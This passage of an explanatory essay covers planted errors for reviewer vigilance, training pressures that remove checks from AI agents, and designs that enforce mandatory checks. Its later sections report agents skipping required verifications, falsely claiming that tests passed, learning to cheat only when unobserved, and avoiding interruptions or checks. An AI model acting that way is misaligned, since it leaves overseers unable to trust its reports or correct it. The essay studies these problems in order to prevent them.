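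Looking less did little harm here. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's assessment made participants' own information only 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer overall, and 2.7 points less likely on statements the AI confidently rated false. Participants' larger mistake was to trust their own judgment too much. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by copying it.

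The best policy in this experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and ask people about the rest. This raised accuracy to 74.9%, from 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o, the model they had used, the share of cases that people should decide would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

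For a task like this one, an employer with a good AI would gain little from paying people to be vigilant. That conclusion depends on all mistakes being equally bad and on the AI's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy. Neither condition holds when the employer's main worry is a rare, expensive error that the AI makes with full confidence.

Other researchers have found larger effects. Stanford's Susan Athey and colleagues developed a theory of how to divide decisions between people and AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes the risk that people who rely on AI will put less effort into finding outstanding job candidates. Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 resumes, some with an algorithm's recommendations. According to Agarwal and colleagues,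 more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and a less precise AI led to higher overall accuracy.

### Planting errors to reward the search

Accuracy pay fails because it depends on errors that hardly ever occur. Yin and colleagues propose creating some on purpose. Before the reviewer sees an item, the employer decides at random, with probability ρ, whether to replace the AI's answer with a wrong one. The employer knows the right answer to these items and pays a bonus b whenever the reviewer restores it. Because the reviewer doesn't know which items contain planted errors, the chance of a bonus is a reason to look carefully at all of them. With the same cost of effort as before,

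effort = ρ × b

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of items carry a planted error and the reviewer earns 10 for catching one, effort stays at 0.5 whether the AI errs on 1% of items or one in a million. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 per item, compared with about 50 for accuracy pay at an error rate of 1%. Planting half as many errors and doubling the bonus would have the same effect on a reviewer who doesn't mind the extra risk of less predictable pay.

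The bonus keeps the reviewer checking even when real errors are too rare to justify the reviews. At an error rate of 1%, an effort of 0.5 prevents damage of 0.475 per item, which is more than the bonuses cost. At 0.1%, the same effort prevents damage of less than 0.05, so the employer would do better to stop the reviews. The scheme breaks even at an error rate of about 0.5%, or somewhat higher once the employer counts the cost of making the planted errors.

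Planting errors also lets an employer measure the detection rate d, which can't be estimated from clean results alone. To test a reviewer on 200 errors, the employer needs about 4,000 items if 5% contain planted errors. At a natural error rate of 0.1%, the same test would take about 200,000 items, and the employer would need some other way to find the errors the reviewer missed.

Yin and colleagues prove these results for reviewers who know the planting rate and the bonus and respond to them rationally. Their experiments don't test whether people do, because they simulated the workers and set their effort by the formula above. The data were real, from a 2020 survey of American voters and a study of protein structure. The task was to estimate a quantity, such as the share of voters who approved of a candidate's message, from labels of uncertain quality. Planting errors and choosing carefully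 which items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in the survey and 70% in the protein study.

The method still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the design assumed. This is evidence that the employer doesn't need to know precisely how burdensome the reviewer finds the work. The simulations don't show whether a real reviewer would respond to a 5% chance of a bonus at all, or would come to treat it as too rare to matter, as people in earlier experiments did with rare losses when they skipped worthwhile checks.

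### Baggage screeners and data labelers

Airports plant errors through threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It immediately tells screeners that the threat was fictional if they report it, or that they missed a projected threat if they clear the bag. Supervisors get a record of how many projected threats each screener found.

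The screener's incentive therefore comes mostly from the feedback and the record, whereas Yin and colleagues would pay a bonus. The projections also make threats appear more often, which should counteract the prevalence effect. The closest evidence for this is the study of newly trained airport screeners described earlier, but those screeners were taking a test, not working at a checkpoint.

A screener's score on projected threats can't show whether projection helps find real ones, and real bombs are too rare to test this. A convincing field test would randomly vary the projection rate across checkpoints, then send people through with hidden objects and count how many the screeners found. Olken's study of Indonesian roads used the same approach.

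Companies that pay people to label data use *gold questions*, items whose correct answers the company already knows. Yin and colleagues note that companies use them to screen workers, weight their labels, and set bonuses and penalties. A gold question works well when the worker labels an item from scratch, because a careless worker will often get it wrong.

Gold questions work badly when an accurate AI suggests the answer first. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a worker who accepts every suggestion gets 99% of the gold questions right. Gold questions can distinguish this worker from a careful one only when the AI is wrong, and a set of 100 has a 37% chance of including no such questions. This is why Yin and colleagues class ordinary gold questions as a form of accuracy pay, subject to the same paradox. To avoid the paradox, the company has to show the worker a wrong suggestion on purpose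 or choose questions that it knows the AI gets wrong.

Their argument explains why companies should change how they use gold questions, but it isn't field evidence that the change would work. A company could get that evidence by randomly assigning some of its labelers to see planted errors and comparing how many natural errors each group missed.

### How planted errors can backfire

Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors. If they can recognize them perfectly before making any effort, they have no reason to check the other items. Yin and colleagues show that if reviewers are only suspicious, their effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error.

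Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious. The reviewer collects the bonus on those and knows that only about 2.6% of the remaining items contain a planted error, so effort on these items falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The reviewer now catches all the obvious planted errors and 26% of the others, which raises the score the employer sees from 50% to 63%, even though the reviewer's success with natural errors has roughly halved. An employer should therefore be suspicious of high scores and compare them with how often reviewers catch natural errors that come to light in other ways.

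Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and that people later corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited. They also include only errors that somebody noticed, so the feedback is censored, as it is in an inspector's own records. Reviewers will probably score better on them than on the errors that people tend to miss.

The alternative is to alter correct answers, which an employer can do in any quantity. But it is hard to choose the size of the change. A careful reviewer may reasonably accept a measurement that is changed too little, while anyone can spot one that is changed too much. Yin and colleagues argue that a slightly unnatural error can still work in tasks such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes much more effort than fixing it. The reviewer still has to read the text to find the error.

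Planted errors can also direct attention to the wrong faults. In the formula, effort is a single number that applies equally to every kind of error, but a real reviewer can look for some kinds and ignore others. If every planted error in a set of financial reports is a misplaced decimal point, a sensible reviewer will check the decimal points and skip the reasoning. Players of the airport screening game missed very rare items even while finding plenty of common ones. An employer can reduce this risk by planting many kinds of error, including rare ones that would do great damage, and scoring each kind separately, but can't plant kinds that nobody has thought of.

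Rewarding reviewers for catching errors may produce false alarms. Suppose the reviewer only has to flag errors, and earns 10 for each planted error flagged. Flagging every item earns 0.5 per item with no effort, while reviewing carefully earns 0.125 net of effort. In the running case, each needless stop costs the employer 10. Deducting about 0.4 for every sound item flagged would make flagging everything unattractive. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by paying only for the correct answer, but this isn't possible where the reviewer can't supply one, as with a baggage screener who can only call for a search.

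Planted errors may make reviewers respond less urgently even when they find a real one. If 5% of items contain planted errors and 1% of the rest contain natural ones, 84% of the errors a reviewer finds are planted. If the natural rate is 0.1%, the share rises to 98%. A screener who sees a bomb on the screen therefore has good reason to assume it is a test, so the system should immediately show whether it is, before that assumption affects what the screener does next.

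The last risk is that planted errors end up in use. With the figures above, reviewers miss planted errors in 25 of every 1,000 items, and the employer has to remove them afterward. At a natural error rate of 1%, the reviews catch only about five natural errors per 1,000 items. If the employer left in more than about one in five of the missed planted errors, the scheme would put more errors into use than it kept out. At a natural rate of 0.1%, the limit is about one in fifty.

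Some designs make planted errors easy to remove. Threat image projection changes only the picture of the bag. Yin and colleagues leave out the items with planted errors when they estimate an average from their labels, and give the other items more weight to compensate. The danger is greater in a shared document or software, where a colleague may copy the planted error before the employer restores the original. There, the employer should plant errors only in a separate copy that nobody but the reviewer can use.

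## How training can remove checks from AI agents

An employer has to give a human reviewer a reason to look for errors, but a developer can change an AI agent's behavior directly through training. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones. The agent keeps a habit of checking only if attempts with the check tend to score higher than attempts without it, so it can lose the habit without ever considering whether the check is worthwhile.

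Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for each check and 100 for each missed fault. If 2% of cases contain a fault, checking loses 1 per case and skipping loses 2 on average, so training should favor the check. But training usually updates the agent after each small batch of cases. About 52% of batches of 32 cases contain no fault, and in those batches checking only lowers the score. Batches that do contain a fault can make up for this, because the penalty for one missed fault equals the penalty for 100 checks.

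Bigger batches give steadier evidence, since only 0.2% of batches of 300 cases contain no fault. Bad luck early in training can still be hard to reverse, because the training program has to compare attempts that include a check with attempts that don't. Once the agent checks only one case in 1,000, about 97% of batches of 32 include no check, so the program can't make that comparison.

### When large losses count for too little

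Some training methods shrink the rare large loss. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe a widely used one called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the program compares the attempts:

credit for an attempt = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose half of the attempts in each group include the check. If the item is sound, attempts with the check score −1 and the rest score 0, which gives credits of −1 and +1. If the item is faulty, the scores are −1 and −100, which gives credits of +1 and −1. The credits are the same size in both cases because the division removes the difference between losing 1 and losing 100. At a base rate of 2%, 98% of groups push the agent toward skipping and 2% push it equally hard toward checking, so training would remove a check that lowers the score by 1 but prevents an average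 loss of 2. The participants in Roth and colleagues' experiments similarly responded more to how often a check helped than to how much it helped.

That calculation is a worst case. If rewards within a group also vary for other reasons, the division shrinks the small penalty for checking as well, and the large loss regains some of its weight. Peng and colleagues' own method subtracts the average of the other attempts without the division, so a missed fault would keep its full weight.

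The reward may also understate the loss from a missed fault. If the scoring rule subtracts at most 10 for each one, the break-even fault rate rises from 1% to 10%. At a base rate of 2%, the recorded loss per case is then 0.2 for skipping and 1 for checking. Training removes the check, which improves the recorded score by 0.8 per case but raises the actual loss from 1 to 2. More data doesn't help, because even a perfectly estimated average of the recorded scores favors skipping.

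Common rewards have a cap of this kind. In a standard formula that Peng and colleagues analyze, a wrong answer scores 0, however serious the mistake. A correct answer scores 1 minus a small penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 500-token check lowers the reward by 0.05, so it has to correct an error about 5% of the time to be worth keeping. If the scoring rule misses a fault altogether, the agent is like the inspectors who learned about faults only by checking and seldom bore the loss.

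### Agents that pay to measure

The clearest demonstration that training can lead an agent to avoid observations that reduce its reward comes from small simulated worlds. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) trained agents that, at every step, chose a move and decided whether to accept a lower reward in order to observe its result. An agent that didn't observe the result relied on its own estimate, based on moves it had measured earlier.

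One of these worlds was a chain of positions with a reward of 1 at the far end and a penalty of 0.05 for each measurement. Within 30 rounds of practice, the agent had replaced all its measurements with estimates. It still reached the far end in about as many steps as an agent that measured every time.

The shift was harmless there because each move always had the same result, so the agent needed to measure it only once. The agent did slightly worse on a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice. It took 18.5 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for an agent that always measured, and made 10.5 measurements.

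When moves sometimes went wrong at random, an agent that started with only a weak preference for measuring switched to its estimates before they were accurate. It lost track of its position and ended up needing more steps and more measurements. On a slippery version of the lake, Bellinger and colleagues had to give measuring a very high starting value, which delayed the agent's shift away from it for about 1,000 rounds. They also kept the rules of each world fixed. If the rules had changed after the agent stopped measuring, its estimates would have gone out of date, with no measurements to correct them.

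These agents still received their reward after a move they hadn't measured. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn later argued in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this is unrealistic, because an agent that doesn't measure can't know how well it did. Their agent instead gets a bonus for each unmeasured step. In a pole-balancing task, the reward was 1 for a measured step and 1.1 for an unmeasured one. The trained agent skipped the measurement on about 56% of steps and kept the pole up for longer than an earlier design that skipped only 27%.

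They warn that an agent may never measure if the bonus is too large. Their own agent can't avoid measuring altogether, because it chooses how many times to repeat a move, up to a limit, and then has to measure.

This work is best read as history. The agents began with no knowledge, and they used measurements to find out where they were, not to check whether someone's work contained a fault. But replacing a check with the agent's own estimate is still harmless only if that estimate is already good.

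### Penalties on length, reflection and tool calls

Language models that reason step by step write out long working before they answer, and every token costs money. Developers have therefore tried many ways of rewarding shorter working, some of which consists of checks, such as redoing a sum. Peng and colleagues compared a plain length penalty with one that relaxes when the model finds a problem hard. For one small model, accuracy and average length in tokens were:

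| Test | Before | Plain length penalty | Penalty adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.9% (1,700) | 77.2% (224) | 86.9% (672) |
| MATH500 | 90.1% (3,093) | 89.1% (2,036) | 88.8% (2,082) |
| AMC23 (competition) | 81.7% (4,993) | 79.4% (3,226) | 83.2% (3,515) |
| AIME25 (harder competition) | 31.1% (8,301) | 27.5% (6,437) | 29.8% (6,109) |

They think accuracy fell because the plain penalty suppressed necessary reasoning on hard problems. But accuracy fell by the most percentage points on the easiest test, where the model cut 87% of its working and its share of wrong answers rose from 13% to 23%. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also found that a penalty on total length held accuracy down, while a penalty aimed at uninformative steps did not. Neither result shows how much of the removed text was checking.

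*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to penalizing checks themselves. Its reward for a correct answer falls as the model uses more words like "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce a second look. A small model's answers became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. A larger model's answers became 35% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training, since Peng and colleagues raised the same small model's accuracy by 3.1 points without a length penalty, though on a slightly different set of tests.

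Yu and colleagues also found more of these words in wrong answers than in right ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more recalculation and self-contradiction in wrong answers, even among responses of similar length. Hard problems could cause both the errors and the rechecking, so neither pattern proves that checking does harm.

The best evidence that some of these checks are redundant comes from an experiment that involved no training. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied passages in which a model rechecks a correct step and merely confirms it. The first word of such a passage tends to have a low probability, so the researchers blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability was low. Output shrank by 8% to 19% across five models, with almost no change in accuracy. The block may also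 have removed some useful checks, but if so, the models made up for the loss.

"Redundant" here means redundant on a mathematics test, where every wrong answer counts the same. A 500-problem test would probably not reveal the loss of a check that catches one error in 1,000, however much that error mattered.

Few researchers have counted checks before and after training. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) gives an example from a single problem, in which the original model confirmed its first correct answer seven times. After one version of the training, the model confirmed it three times, and after another, it didn't confirm it at all. All the checks that training removed came after the model had already reached the correct answer.

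Counting checks before and after training isn't enough to show that a penalty reduced them; developers also need a comparison group trained without the penalty. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracked words such as "verify" and "double-check" while a model learned from worked examples, with no penalty for checking. In correct answers, the frequency of these words halved after 10 training steps, then rose to about three times its original level by step 20. A developer who compared only the start with step 10 might have mistaken the drop for the effect of a penalty.

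*VerlTool* (2025) reports that a model learning to write database queries soon ran fewer of its queries to see the results, because it had memorized what to expect. This closely resembles the shift from measurements to estimates. In the same project, a model learning to research questions made many more searches as training went on, since it couldn't memorize what the searches would return.

*ToolSciVer* (2026) trained models to judge scientific claims with the help of tools, such as one that extracts the numbers from a chart. Adding a reward for using tools sparingly, and changing nothing else, cut tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example. Accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of claims, so the model seems to have dropped calls it didn't need. But it used these tools to gather evidence for an answer, not to check work that was probably already right.

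Training can also lead a model to stop using a tool without penalizing its use. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained one image model without access to its zoom tool. Afterward, the model rarely zoomed in, even on images where zooming would have helped. A newer model, already familiar with the tool, was much less sensitive to how it was trained. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may also teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they are useful.

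The definition of a needless call matters too. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes a call if a competent model could have answered correctly without it, and gives trivial arithmetic as an example. By that standard, almost every mandatory check on a reliable agent is needless. The developer would have to exempt these checks, or the reward would train the agent to skip them.

Training can also strengthen checking. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that a model that learned to state its confidence began to check its work more when it was unsure, although nobody had trained it to do so. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own answers also improved the answers.

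None of these experiments isolates the most important effect here, that of penalizing a mandatory check during training. Isolating it would require training the same model with and without the penalty, then counting both the checks each version makes and the faults it misses.

### Do finished agents skip required checks?

Some agents skip checks, though the rate depends heavily on the check. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and looks for violations in the record of its work. They applied it to 424 simulated customer-service conversations by three models that are now old. The conversations came from a benchmark that scores only the outcome, such as whether the right flight was canceled.

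Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score in 58 conversations, and 48 of those (83%) contained at least one violation. Most violations were unrelated to checking. Across all 140 of the model's conversations, the most common violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which happened 449 times. The count also included 30 skipped verifications and 11 sums that the model did without the required calculator. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity.

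These cases differ in seriousness. In one of the skipped calculations, the agent added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507. In the main example of a skipped verification, the agent canceled two flights and didn't look up the bookings again to confirm. The second lookup came from a plan that AgentPex had generated, so the agent had not clearly broken an instruction. Changing an account without verifying the customer, however, plainly violates policy.

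Coding agents do better on the most familiar check, running the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models ran tests before 97% of 55,487 submissions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two agents did so in all 288 steps where the researcher could read their commands.

The tests often told them little. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden requirements, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The agents were testing what they had written, not what the user had asked for. (Testing may still have helped earlier, by exposing faults that the agents then fixed.)

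*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in ten recent agents that extended their own software over several stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing, 53% met the hidden requirements, barely more than the 50% of all stages that did. After a stage failed, the agents missed the error in 95% of the stages that followed.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. Agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

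*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 32 whole work sessions for each coding agent. The reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview describe it skipping or merging steps and reporting that all checks had passed when some had failed. Seven of the 32 reviews of its final results flagged unreliable validation or reporting. With so few sessions per agent, the reviews are more useful for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are.

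Larger samples from real projects are less informative about checks specifically. Many developers keep a file of standing instructions for their coding agents. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) tested 2,053 such instructions against the code that agents submitted. Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time, but 37.3% of instructions were not followed in any submission examined. The average was 49.2% for instructions about testing and 63.6% for those about implementation details.

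These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant submissions, and in a sample of the scripts that measured compliance, only 71% did so correctly. The study also misses many of the checks that matter here, because submitted code can't show whether an agent obeyed an instruction such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for likely mistakes).

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for that evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Most such claims need not involve a skipped check. Among 339 claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and the checks had passed, and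 6% misreported the result of a check.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined a narrower claim, that the agent had verified its final code. In 22 of 510 runs under one setup (about 4%) and 32 of 510 under another (about 6%), the claim was made even though no relevant check followed the last change. *Relic* (2026), which enforces checks from outside the agent, refused 26 actions over 25 coding runs because the code had changed since the last check.

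### Is cost the reason, and is training the cause?

A skipped check alone doesn't show why the agent skipped it. The agent may have lost track of an instruction in a long session, misread it, or judged the step unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that does sums without the calculator may be saving time or tokens, but they didn't test this.

Podivilov and colleagues offer a hint that skipping steps can help an agent. Two DeepSeek models earned nearly equal overall scores in different ways. The Pro version kept more carefully to required steps and pauses, while the Flash version skipped more of them and finished more work within the fixed budget. This shows a benefit from skipping steps, but it doesn't show that Flash skipped them because of that benefit.

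The strongest evidence on why agents skip checks is still Lijo's experiment, in which a Claude reviewer looked up fewer figures when its instructions implied that lookups would waste time. That reviewer was allowed to skip lookups and was given the time at stake as numbers. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study had four hours for each stage, and rerunning one test would usually have taken little of that. Overconfidence seems at least as good an explanation as saving time for why they didn't rerun it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could vary how long a mandatory check takes while keeping the instructions and the fault rate the same.

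The evidence that training caused the skipping is even weaker. The simulated worlds show that training can lead agents to skip checks, and the database queries in *VerlTool* show something similar in a language model, but nobody required those agents to measure or to run the queries. The studies of customer-service and coding agents examined finished products, so they can't show whether an earlier version of the same model checked more. Yang and colleagues suggest that evaluators who credit an agent's claims of success without examining the records may reinforce false reports during training. Their hypothesis concerns reporting rather than skipped checks, and they did not train a model to test it.

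To test whether penalizing checks during training makes an agent skip them, a developer could train with the penalty in some runs and without it in others. The developer would save copies of the agent at intervals in each run and give every copy the same tasks, with a mandatory check and some planted faults. If later copies skipped the check more often only in the runs with the penalty, the penalty would be the likely cause. The planted faults would show whether the skipped checks had been worth making.

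## Designs that keep a mandatory check in place

A developer can keep a check in use without knowing why agents skip it. Suppose 2% of items are faulty, and an agent loses 1 for each check but none of the 100 lost when a fault is missed. The total loss per item is 1 if every item is checked and 2 on average if none are, so the check is worth requiring. But the agent saves 1 each time it skips, so it never checks if it is free to choose.

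### Gates outside the agent

In the most direct design, software outside the agent runs the check and blocks the action until the item passes, so the agent cannot skip the check. This reduces the total loss from 2 to 1 per item, whatever the agent believes about the fault rate. But the developer bears the loss from every check even if faults become rare, and loses 10 whenever a false alarm stops a sound item.

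Some mandatory checks add almost no delay. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested one that screens the commands AI agents send to a computer for broken syntax, programs that aren't installed, and options that a program doesn't list. On 9,930 test commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, with a median run time of 2.55 milliseconds. When it ignored one ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7% and it missed no additional errors.

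In the running case, blocking 7% of sound items would lose about 0.7 per item, nearly as much as a full check. All the false alarms came from the test of options, so Althoubi proposes blocking a command only for broken syntax or a missing program, and warning the agent about doubtful options. Because the blocking tests raised no false alarms, they are close to free information, which a rational agent never turns down.

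These blocking tests caught half of the invalid commands, but that figure depends on the benchmark's mix of errors, which was equal numbers of four kinds. Althoubi tried only 42 commands from a real model, and all were valid, so we don't know how many real mistakes the gate would stop. The gate also doesn't check whether a valid command is the right one, so a correctly written command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

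Many mandatory checks require judgment, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives these checks to a second language model. Before each call that would change a record, the second model reads the policy and the conversation, marks each requirement as met or not met, and allows or blocks the call.

*Soteria* (2026) instead enforces rules written in a formal language. Its developers needed a few hours per benchmark to turn the written policies into formal rules, and spent most of that time reading the policy and checking the generated rules. This care is necessary because a gate with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

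### Charging for the check either way

A developer can let the agent choose whether to check each item but charge the agent 1 per item either way, so that skipping a check saves nothing.

This agent bears none of the loss from missed faults, so it loses 1 whether or not it runs the check and is indifferent between the two. In training, methods such as GRPO compare each attempt with the group's average, so a penalty on every attempt cancels out. Whether the agent keeps the check then depends on its old habits and on chance. If the agent also bore the full loss from missed faults, it would run a perfect check at any base rate above zero.

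Small changes can end an agent's indifference between checking and skipping. If the developer charges for tokens but forgets that a check also counts against a time limit, the agent again gains by skipping. Bearing a small share of the loss can make the agent prefer to check. At a base rate of 2%, an agent that bears 5 of the 100 loses 0.1 per item by skipping. Without the sunk charge, the same agent would gain 0.9 per item by skipping.

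If tokens inside the check are exempt from the length penalty, an agent could also do unrelated work there, so the developer should limit the exemption to roughly the number of tokens the check needs.

Rewarding the agent for each check gives it a reason to check, but it may be the wrong reason. With a reward of 1.1 per check, the agent gains from checking even if it ignores the result. *LocalAgent* (2026), which describes training a model to decide when to verify details with a tool, warns that simply adding a reward for tool use to the reward for a correct answer can make the model pursue tool use at the expense of accuracy.

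### Limits on harm and limits on skipping

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the developer keeps some quantity, such as harm, separate from the reward and sets a limit on its average. A common method combines the two using a number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

score = average reward − λ × (average harm − limit)

Training changes the agent's behavior to raise the score and adjusts λ along the way. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ grows when harm exceeds the limit, so harm counts for more. When harm is below the limit, λ shrinks, but never below zero.

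Suppose the reward subtracts 1 per check, and the developer limits the harm from missed faults to an average of 1 per item. Each unit of harm lowers the score by λ. At a base rate of 2%, a check prevents an average harm of 2, so it adds 2λ to the score. The agent gains by checking if λ is above 0.5 and by skipping if it is below. In the long run, λ fluctuates around 0.5 and the agent checks about half the items, which keeps average harm at the limit.

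If the base rate falls to 0.5%, the agent can skip every check and still cause an average harm of only 0.5. The limit then has no effect, so λ falls to zero and the agent stops checking. *CAPO* (2026), which uses the same method to improve the instructions given to AI agents, states the general rule that, under suitable conditions, a constraint that isn't tight has a multiplier of zero.

Dropping the check at 0.5% would be right if the loss were really 100 and the rate did not change. But developers often make a check mandatory because they fear a rare disaster. Suppose one item in 10,000 has a fault that causes a loss of 50,000. A check that costs 1 then prevents an average loss of 5 per item, so it is well worth running. Yet a limit of 1 on the average loss per item still permits one such disaster in every 50,000 items, and an agent can meet it by checking only 80% of items.

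The multiplier also responds badly to rare events. About 90% of batches of 1,000 items contain no such fault, so λ falls in those batches even if the agent checks nothing. λ jumps after a disaster, then falls again while the agent is checking, because successful checks also keep the measured harm at zero. The agent can therefore fall into a cycle of checking for a while after each disaster and then stopping.

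*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent does no harm in 90 of 100 attempts and harm of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average harm of 10 is within a limit of 25, but one attempt in ten does harm of four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also found this pattern in simulated robots. In a navigation task, one standard method kept average harm to 19, but the worst tenth of its attempts averaged 139.

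Lee, Pougkakiotis and Saglam (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, propose constraints that give more weight to extreme outcomes. One such constraint limits the average harm in the worst tenth of cases. If faults occur in fewer than one in ten cases, all the harm falls in that tenth, so the constraint is just a stricter limit on the overall average. In the running case, a limit of 1 on the worst tenth would let the check lapse at base rates below 0.1%, instead of below 1%.

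Stricter limits can also keep an agent from doing its task. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints in a navigation task full of hazards, the robots were earning almost no reward by the time the worst tenth of their attempts met the limit. In some walking and running tasks, however, the robots met the limit and still performed well.

A limit on how often an agent may skip a check keeps the check in use even when faults are rare. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) let a designer state how often an agent should show a given behavior. They first tried to get the same result in a navigation game by adding penalties to the reward. With two required behaviors, only two of 49 penalty combinations produced an agent that obeyed and played well. With three required behaviors, none of 343 combinations did.

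A developer could use this approach to require that the agent skip at most 1% of checks. The multiplier λ then settles near 1, where the penalty for a skip equals the saving, and the agent checks 99% of items. The calculation doesn't depend on the base rate of faults. If the agent stops checking, the skips are visible in every batch, including batches with no faults. λ can stay at zero only if the agent would meet the limit without a penalty.

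But the agent may choose which 1% to skip. If some checks take longer than others, it saves the most time by skipping the longest, which may be on the most complicated items. To limit this, the developer can set separate limits for different kinds of item. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that multiplier methods don't bound violations during training. λ also no longer applies once training ends, so a check that must never be skipped still needs a gate.

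### Safe interruptibility

An agent that can't skip a mandatory check may learn to avoid triggering it. Suppose a coding agent can finish a task by changing a payment file, which earns a reward of 10 but triggers a check that reduces the reward by 1. A clumsy workaround earns 9.5 and triggers no check. If training includes that reduction in the task's reward, changing the file earns only 9, and the agent will learn to prefer the workaround.

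*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, studies this problem for emergency stops. In their example, a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so the shutdowns unintentionally teach it to stay indoors.

One design temporarily overrides the agent's actions and uses a learning method that doesn't count the override against what the agent did before it. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

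Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. It values each action by assuming the agent will make the best available choice at the next step. In the coding example, that choice would be to skip the check, so a Q-learning agent values the payment file at 10 and prefers it. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including the forced check, so a Sarsa agent values the file at 9 and picks the workaround. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the agent would have taken without the override.

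The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, though their probability can gradually approach 100%. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, also notes that Q-learning needs enough exploration. A gate that has blocked every unchecked action since training began doesn't meet this condition, because the agent never finds out what reward it would get for skipping the check.

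Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the property extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behavior directly to increase its reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent trained purely to maximize the reward it receives will adapt to overrides. In one experiment, a supervisor simulated each agent before letting it do a real task, and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. A Q-learning agent tried to cheat in both settings, so the supervisor caught it. In all 100 training runs, an agent trained by a form of policy search learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task.

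GRPO also rewards whole attempts, so it is probably closer to policy search than to Q-learning. If a forced check lowers an attempt's score, training may teach a language model to avoid the check. Not penalizing attempts for running the check would remove that pressure, but the model would still have an incentive to fool a check that stops it from earning a reward.

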